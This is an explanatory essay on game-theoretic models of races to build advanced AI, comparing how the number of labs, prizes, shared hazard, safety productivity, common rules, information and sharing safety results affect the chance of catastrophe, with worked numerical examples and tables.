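Suppose everyone knows that team A is 0.2 more skilled than team B. B can cut its safety to zero, so A will lose if it chooses a safety level above 0.2. A therefore chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the teams were less hostile, and B got half the benefit when A succeeded, A could raise its safety level to 0.4 before B preferred to overtake it, and the chance of disaster would drop to 60 percent.

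With two hostile teams, the leader is ahead by a third on average, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the average lead shrinks to a sixth and the risk rises to 83 percent. If skill mattered twice as much, ranging from 0 to 2, the risk with two teams would be 42 percent.

If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, the best safety level is 1/2 with two teams, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and 1/5 with five teams, which gives an 80 percent chance. Both risks are lower than when everyone knows everyone's skill, because teams that know where they stand usually find that the race is close.

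*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which this knowledge can also reduce risk, because developers that discover they are far apart compete less. In the simplified race, two teams are more than 0.5 apart a quarter of the time, and when they know this, the risk falls below 50 percent.

### The prize and the shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts three competing labs into his earlier model. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the takeoff period. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. One lab wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and all three labs' other value.

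Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay at every lab would cut the total hazard. With N labs, a lab that delays alone removes only V/N. It also loses r through discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if

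V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In Gan's main case, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A lab will wait another month only if a month's delay across the industry would remove at least 8.3 percentage points of hazard. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab's odds of winning would change and the industry would count the whole hazard. A month's delay would then be worthwhile even if it removed as little as 0.25 points.

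| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
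| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50 percent on capability research, so the model isn't evidence that the prize drives real companies. The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If that risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the prize accounts for slightly less of the gap than the shared hazard does. The common rule is also best only for the labs' own payoffs, which leave out customers' gains from getting better AI sooner.

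If only one lab restrains its capability research, the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. When that lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

### When better safety leads to faster development

Gan also varies how much safety knowledge a month of research produces, which shows what safety progress is worth after labs adjust their speed.

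| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their original speed | Risk after racing labs adjust | Risk under the best common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

Racing labs cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain from more productive safety research by going faster. With more safety knowledge, a month's delay removes less of the remaining hazard, so they lose less safety by speeding up.

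Even after this response, safety progress is worth far more in the race than under a common rule. Raising the productivity of safety research by a quarter cuts the risk by about 9 percentage points among racing labs but by less than 1 point under the rule, because the rule has already removed most of the danger. A donor who can't influence the race therefore has more reason to fund safety research. But the rule at today's productivity leaves far less risk than a race with twice the productivity.

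Requiring more safety research has a similar limit. If every lab must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, racing labs put the rest into capability research and the risk falls only to 54 percent. The White House accord leaves companies free to choose their speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

The response can cancel the whole gain. In an illustration with invented numbers, two developers compete for a prize worth 20, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each can be careful, which adds 4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or fast, which adds 12. They have equal chances of winning at the same speed, but a fast developer has an 80 percent chance against a careful one.

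Whatever its rival does, a developer that goes fast therefore raises its chance of winning by 30 points, a gain of 6. It also adds 8 points of risk, a loss of 8, so both developers are careful and the total risk is 8 percent. Both then get a method that removes part of the danger at either speed.

| Danger that remains | Speed both choose | Total risk | Total risk if both had stayed careful |
|---|---|---|---|
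| All | Careful | 8% | 8% |
| Seven-eighths | Careful | 7% | 7% |
| Half | Fast | 12% | 4% |
| A quarter | Fast | 6% | 2% |

A small safety improvement doesn't change the two developers' speed, so they keep the whole benefit. When the method halves the danger, the expected loss from the extra risk of going fast is only 4, so both speed up and the total risk rises. When it removes three-quarters of the danger, the total risk falls, but two-thirds of the possible gain is lost.

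If the prize is worth 40, both developers are already going fast and the total risk is 24 percent. A method that halves the danger then halves the total risk, because neither can go any faster.

The effect of a safety method also depends on whether it makes speed less dangerous or makes caution slow a developer down less. Suppose the prize is still 40 and the dangers are unchanged, but better tools let a careful developer work almost as quickly, giving it a 40 percent chance against a fast one. Going fast now gains a developer only 4 and still loses it 8 through the added danger. Both developers therefore become careful, and the total risk falls from 24 percent to 8 percent, although going fast is as dangerous as before. A safety test that takes a day instead of a month could have this effect.

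### Whether restraint spreads

In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one lab's restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down after a small act of restraint if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other value, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times that value, so rivals barely respond to a small reduction in one lab's research.

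Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk but slows them down. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026). A promise alone is not enough, because the firm may still gain by breaking it.

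As in Gan's model, more competitors mean more danger. If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each firm expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda reasons that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. With few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm can devote more to safety, while with many firms they increase the danger. Giving every developer more computing power could therefore help or harm, depending on how many developers there are.

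Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race that safety progress can stop. Two firms can change speed at any time, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate that neither controls. Only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold is there a risk of disaster, which would end all profits for both firms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year at full speed increases a firm's own profits by 20 percent and reduces its rival's by 10 percent. A firm above the threshold faces a 4 percent yearly hazard, no matter how far above it is. If safety progresses at a fraction g of capability's top speed and both firms slow to that pace, each gives up (1 − g) × 10 percent of profit growth a year. A leader that slows down alone while its rival catches up gives up (1 − g) × 20 percent.

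| Speed of safety progress (g) | Cost if both slow down | Cost if the leader slows down alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | Both race |
| 70% | 3% | 6% | Both may race or both may slow down |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | Racing no longer lasts |

At 50 percent, the firms lose more by slowing down than they gain by avoiding the 4 percent hazard. At 70 percent, both firms would be better off slowing down together, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep racing. At 90 percent, even a leader acting alone gains by slowing down for a while.

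Raising g from 50 to 55 percent would achieve nothing here, because the firms would keep racing under the same hazard, with a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Above 60 percent, an agreement becomes possible and could bring that chance to zero. Safety progress can therefore have little value for a long time and then become very valuable. This jump in value depends partly on the hazard being constant. If danger grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can persist even when safety progresses almost as fast as capability.

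Faster safety progress makes firms slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because staying safe then means giving up less growth. In Gan's model it makes labs speed up, because speed has become less dangerous.

The models also differ on whether knowing about a rival's progress improves safety. In a one-off race like Armstrong and colleagues', knowing that a rival is close can make a team cut safety. When firms can respond over time, this knowledge helps because each firm can see whether the other has broken an agreement and start racing if it has. A firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts.

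With g at 70 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, the agreement in the example lasts only if firms can see each other's progress within about 4.8 years. If the hazard is 3.1 percent instead of 4 percent, that limit falls to about five months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in companies could shorten such delays.

### Whether a cautious developer should keep its lead

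A cautious developer might want to speed up even if it thinks AI is dangerous. If it is six months ahead when it finishes AGI, it can spend six months making the system safer and still launch first. Bostrom found this kind of pause relatively attractive. The argument relies on the belief that somebody else will build AGI anyway, which the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes.

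A hypothetical developer is 24 months from AGI and its rival is 30 months away. The developer will launch when the rival catches up. Safety work with the finished system achieves three times as much per month as safety work before it exists.

| | Months before AGI | Months with the finished system | Safety work, in ordinary months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 24 | 6 | 42 |
| Developer finishes 3 months sooner | 21 | 9 | 48 |
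| Rival also finishes 2 months sooner | 21 | 7 | 42 |
| Rival also finishes 3 months sooner | 21 | 6 | 39 |

If the rival doesn't react, speeding up leaves the launch date unchanged and moves three months of safety work to the more productive period. If the rival speeds up by two months, the benefit disappears. In general, let the developer gain *a* months, the rival gain *b* months, and a month with the finished system be worth *m* ordinary months. Speeding up then helps safety only if

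m × (a − b) > a.

If the finished system makes safety research no more productive, m is 1, and any reaction from the rival makes the speed-up harmful. The speed-up also helps only if the developer stops when it said it would, because launching immediately loses three months of safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a developer could keep such a lead. They estimate that AI companies are at level 2 or 3 of a five-level security scale whose top level protects against the most capable states. A state could therefore steal a finished model and catch up immediately. In the example, the developer would then have 21 months of safety work and no pause. A rival that feared permanent defeat might also sabotage the developer's data centres.

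They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for safety work for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Much of today's safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. In Carlsmith's terms, risk evaluation needs capability restraint to be effective.

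Their main argument is about two countries that can each race or hold back. They score each outcome twice, first as supporters of racing see it and then after allowing for the dangers of a race and the difficulty of gaining a decisive advantage.

| One country's score | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the corrections | 3 | 1 |

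Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with the corrected scores, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. Their case therefore works only if holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real payoffs shows how much holding back would need to influence the rival. Suppose the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing if the country races. Holding back is then better if it lowers that chance below 60 percent under the corrected scores, or below about 27 percent under the supporters' scores.

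Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect some influence over whether a rival races. Racing can convince a rival that it has to race too, while agreements with inspections and penalties can make restraint more attractive. In 2025, they saw no full race between countries yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless, but note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

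Supporters of racing have to assume that the rival's plans are largely fixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what can follow from this assumption. In its model, each side expects the same risk of catastrophe whether it wins or loses, so the risk drops out of its decision and the fear of being overtaken dominates. A country in that position has no safety reason to let its rival win. The risk affects the decision again if the country's restraint would delay the rival or make it more careful.

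The case for using a lead is strongest if the rival is reckless, can't copy the leader's work and won't speed up in response. It is weakest if the rival is about equally careful and is watching the leader. Public statements are only weak evidence of which kind of rival a developer faces. Several heads of American AI companies endorsed pacing in September 2026, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can both prefer a slower pace and still race.

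### Sharing safety results

A safety result that one developer keeps private protects people only from that developer's systems. In Gan's main case, each of the three labs causes a third of the hazard. If one lab cut its hazard by 30 percent and no lab changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 71 percent. If all three used the same method, it would fall to 62 percent.

Sharing a safety method can raise total risk if it encourages a careful rival to speed up. In the two-developer illustration with a prize of 20, suppose only one developer has the method that halves the danger. It goes fast and adds 6 points of risk, while its rival stays careful and adds 4, for a total of 10 percent. If it shares the method, both go fast and the total rises to 12 percent. With a prize of 40, both go fast either way, so sharing lowers the total from 18 percent to 12.

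A private method also improves its owner's chance of winning. In the first of these cases, the owner's chance rises from 50 to 80 percent because the risk of going fast is now low enough to accept. That gives companies a commercial reason to do safety research, but also to keep the results secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

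By contrast, labs in Gan's model that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace of the common rule. No lab can get ahead, and research at one lab makes every lab's systems more capable and more dangerous, so each lab has to count the full hazard it adds. Real publication is slower and less complete, which restores part of the advantage of racing. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published results.
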